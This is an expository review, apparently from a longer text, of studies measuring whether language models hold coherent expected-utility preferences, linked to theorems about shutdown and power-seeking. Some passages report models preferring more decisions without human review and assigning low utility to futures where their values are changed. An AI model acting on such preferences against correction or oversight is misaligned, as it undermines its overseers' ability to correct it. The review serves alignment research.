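In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, because some models tend to pick a particular letter. Their 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about a sample, concentrating on pairs that seemed close in utility.

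The tester then looks for preference cycles in the answers. A system that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, on average, so the tested system's rate should be lower than that.

The next step is to fit a utility function. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The fitted probability that the model picks x over y is

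Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The tester keeps some comparisons out of the fit and checks whether the numbers predict them. Finally, the tester adds lotteries to the list, fits a value for each as if it were one more outcome, and compares that value with the lottery's expected utility.

If a trained agent can't answer questions, the tester could instead build a device on which button 1 gives 000 for certain and button 2 gives 101 with probability p and 001 otherwise, and vary p until the agent switches buttons. The agent has to know p, though, and if it can learn p only through further training, that training may change the preferences the tester wants to measure.

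### A pass and a failure

Suppose a tester asks a language model about three of the lamp's histories and an even gamble on 101 and 001. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every variance be 1/2, so the square root in the formula is 1.

| Choice | System that passes | System that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 101 over 000 | 84% | 84% |
| 000 over 001 | 84% | 84% |
| 101 over 001 | 98% | 98% |
| Gamble over 000 | 50% | 31% |
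| Gamble over 001 | 84% | 69% |
| 101 over gamble | 84% | 93% |
| **Fitted value of the gamble** | **1** | **0.5** |
| **Expected utility of the gamble** | **1** | **1** |

Since Φ(1) is 0.84, the first two rows put the utilities of 001, 000 and 101 at 0, 1 and 2. The gamble's expected utility is then 1, so an expected-utility agent should be indifferent between the gamble and 000. The system in the last column usually prefers 000. It has no cycles, and its fitted values predict all six percentages correctly, but it doesn't value the gamble at its expected utility. A good fit is therefore no evidence about how a system values lotteries until the tester makes the last comparison.

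This test estimates the gaps between utilities from how often the system changes its answer to the same comparison. A perfectly consistent expected-utility agent never changes its answer, so its answers reveal only a ranking, and the fitted gaps could be badly wrong even though the agent satisfies every axiom.

Calibrating with lotteries avoids the problem. In the loose-wire example, it gave utilities of 0.5 for 000 and 0.3 for 100, so an expected-utility agent should be indifferent between an even gamble on those two histories and a gamble that gives 101 with probability 0.4 and 001 otherwise. A system passes if its preference between the gambles switches when the probability of 101 is 0.4, but fails if it switches at 0.3, even if its answers are steady.

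### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' answers were more coherent. Cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, and the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately. The average gap between a lottery's fitted value and its expected utility also shrank. The trend was similar when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, such as when the outcome depended on who won an election.

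These results support treating large models as approximate expected-utility choosers when they answer questions of this kind. The approximation may be good enough for a theorem to apply. If the noise in a system's choices is the same for every option, its choice probabilities depend only on expected utilities, and Turner and Tadepalli's result for weaker decision rules covers that system. Their result doesn't cover a system whose choice depends on which option is presented first.

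Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by translating the questions, adding typing errors, changing the option labels and placing the questions inside software-engineering logs. Utilities from the different versions correlated strongly in both models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The order of the options still affected answers when models were unsure. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

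The same habit could hide a gap in preferences, because a forced choice doesn't let the system answer "neither". The tester could check for a gap by slightly improving one option, as with the extra dollar for the Fabergé egg. A system with a gap may still pick "A". A gap matters because the orbit proof assumes completeness.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) put the claim about coherence to a harder test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, which gave 100 seven-step ladders. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. If a model prefers an outcome to a statement, it should also prefer an improved version of the outcome to that statement, so the rate at which it chooses the outcome over the statements should never fall from one step to the next stronger one.

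On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these curves never fell. The share ranged from 10.1% for a model without instruction training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

The score is not as bad as it looks, because a single dip makes the whole curve fail. If the six steps failed independently, a failure rate of about 8% per step would produce a score near 60%. Smooth rising curves also fitted the data closely. A model with this pattern may misrank outcomes that are close together but still choose predictably between outcomes that are far apart, and predictions about shutdown often require only that.

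Ajayi and colleagues found that consistency did not improve steadily with model size. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was more consistent than the largest, with or without reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. So a tester can't assume that a more capable system will be more coherent, and has to test each system with the settings it will have in use.

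### Independence, Allais choices and risk

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that didn't. One of them, Qwen3-4B, chose between a sure gain and a gamble almost exactly according to their average payoffs. But when a prompt told it to act with mild fear, it never gambled. A utility function fitted to the model's choices therefore describes the model with a particular prompt.

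The same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one. This could reflect pessimism about the unknown chance, which is compatible with expected utility. To rule that out, a tester would also offer the opposite bet. A system that avoids both sides of the unknown bet has no single probability for it, so each of its policies no longer has a single lottery for the theorems to compare.

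A failed Allais test is also open to interpretation. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that the usual Allais pattern can come from violating independence or from being unable to compare some options. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that describing the outcomes in more detail can remove the violation. A tester who keeps the expected-utility model by using these more detailed outcomes must also count copies over them, which may change the result.

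*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models largely satisfied its measures of completeness, transitivity and continuity. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding another option doesn't change how a system chooses between the original ones. This condition differs from the independence axiom, despite the similar name, and theorems that compare option sets also need it.

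*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of risk attitudes. In one experiment, each model chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount when it reached about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. The figure for GPT-5.6 is as close to the gamble's average payoff of 10 as the test could detect.

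None of these switching points violates expected utility. GPT-4.1's answer fits any utility function in which the utility of 7.6 tokens is halfway between the utilities of 0 and 20 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values extra tokens. They also used only 50-50 gambles, so their data can't show how models treat small chances of extreme outcomes, which a decision to seek power might involve.

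Dollar gambles gave a similar result. Each paid half or one and a half times its average with equal probability. To avoid the risk, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted about 5% less than the average when it was $10 and about 15% less when it was $10 million. Logarithmic utility would give 13.4% at every scale, so it can't explain the change, though a utility function that curves more sharply for larger sums could. Someone who tested these models only with small sums would still mispredict their choices with large ones.

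Effects of wording and order are harder to reconcile with the expected-utility model, because changing the wording or order leaves the lotteries unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave almost the same answers in every format. Opus 5's switching point moved by up to 1.46 tokens, depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the steadier models simply calculate each option's average payoff and pick the option with the higher one. Older models usually calculated the averages correctly too, but more often chose against them because of details in the scenario. If the researchers are right, passing the test shows that a model treats lottery questions as arithmetic, which may be weak evidence of what it would do with an opportunity to gain power.

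One scenario came close to the subject of the theorems. An AI system chose between a guaranteed number of decisions per hundred that it could make without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. In sample answers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble averaged 45. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 and wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. Accepting 14 would suggest extreme caution in a system that prefers more autonomy, but a system that prefers less would make the same choice without being cautious.

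Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. On the autonomy question, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. Mikaelson and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis. A refusal isn't evidence of indifference, and a tester who discards refusals may get a utility function that covers only the questions the model answered.

### Do the answers guide what the system does?

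Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the two ways of asking give similar answers, but it is weak evidence about how the models would act, because the choices were hypothetical.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer compared the texts.

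| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first row is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have written better texts, and the last shows that they didn't ignore the consequences altogether. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the result is still good evidence against assuming that a fitted utility function works as a goal. A theorem about what an agent does can't be applied using a coherent ranking that doesn't affect the agent's actions.

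Preferences do affect some behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' refusals and their advice about donations matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models worked on a task that earned a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it.

Games allow a more direct comparison. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the final round of several games, when there is nothing left to plan for. In every game, each model earned more for itself than its answers predicted. A tester who relied on the answers would have underestimated how strongly these models pursued their own payoffs.

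A system's choices don't reveal its utilities unless the tester also knows its beliefs. So Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then infer the utilities that would best explain the decision. Without the probabilities, a tester could mistake a controller that wrongly believes its wire is broken for one that prefers the lamp dark.

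Some developers build agents that estimate a person's utility function by prompting a language model to estimate what the person would pay for various things. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function reproduces such judgments. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. When it doesn't, the utility function that the agent maximises depends on which questions the developer asked.

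### Outcomes or the system's own conduct

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with their choices in more detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that these scenarios were still hypothetical. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen task.

Models favoured the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. This correlation was −0.67, and it weakened to −0.60 when Wang and colleagues removed models that strongly favoured options in one position. For choices between work assignments, the correlation was only −0.25 with those models removed,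 so position bias may explain much of any trend.

These are real choices, but they concern only the model's next reply. By itself, a preference for writing metaphors over sorting words gives a model no reason to avoid being shut down afterwards. A goal of writing as many metaphors as possible over time would, since the model can't write any after shutdown. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish the preference from the goal, because both would lead to the same reply.

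The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* involve both kinds of preference, since some describe the world and others describe the model's activities, such as spending three hours on an infographic. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some situations as means to others. They wrote 20 short scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two final ones. The larger the model, the more the value it placed on a starting situation depended on where that situation was likely to lead. The pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. This is some evidence of preferences about consequences, though only one step ahead.

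A tester could check the lamp controller more directly by asking it to compare two runs with the same readings but different presses. If it is indifferent whenever only the presses after shutdown differ, its utility function scores observation histories, at least in those runs, and the four-to-one count is relevant. If it strongly prefers some of these runs to others, the tester should count action-observation histories instead, and the advantage of staying on may disappear.

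### Using a measured utility function

If a system passes all these tests, the tester can predict its choices from the measured utilities and stop counting permuted variants. Usually, a tester will have measured only some of the utilities. Suppose that for a controller with a sound wire, 000 scores 0.9, 100 and 110 score less, and the tester's best guess is that the utilities of 101 and 111 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then best with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 000 scored 0.3 and still beat 100 and 110, the probability would be 0.09. With no measurements, the probability was 0.2. A theorem about permutations can still help with the unmeasured outcomes, but a single measured value can affect the probability of shutdown more than the theorem does.

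The measurements also show that the variants aren't equally likely. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another more closely, and Wang and colleagues found a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between models' preferences over types of question. If training picked variants at random from an orbit, the correlations would average about zero. The fraction of variants that favour staying on is therefore a poor estimate of the probability that a new language model will favour staying on.

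Mazeika and colleagues tested directly whether models prefer power. They scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' utilities. The correlation was moderate for non-coercive power and didn't change with scale. For coercive power, it became strongly negative in most of the larger models. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when the reversal was severe. These are stated preferences, and the researchers caution that they don't show present models resisting changes to their values. Testing for resistance would require giving a model a real opportunity to resist and checking whether its behavior matches its utilities.
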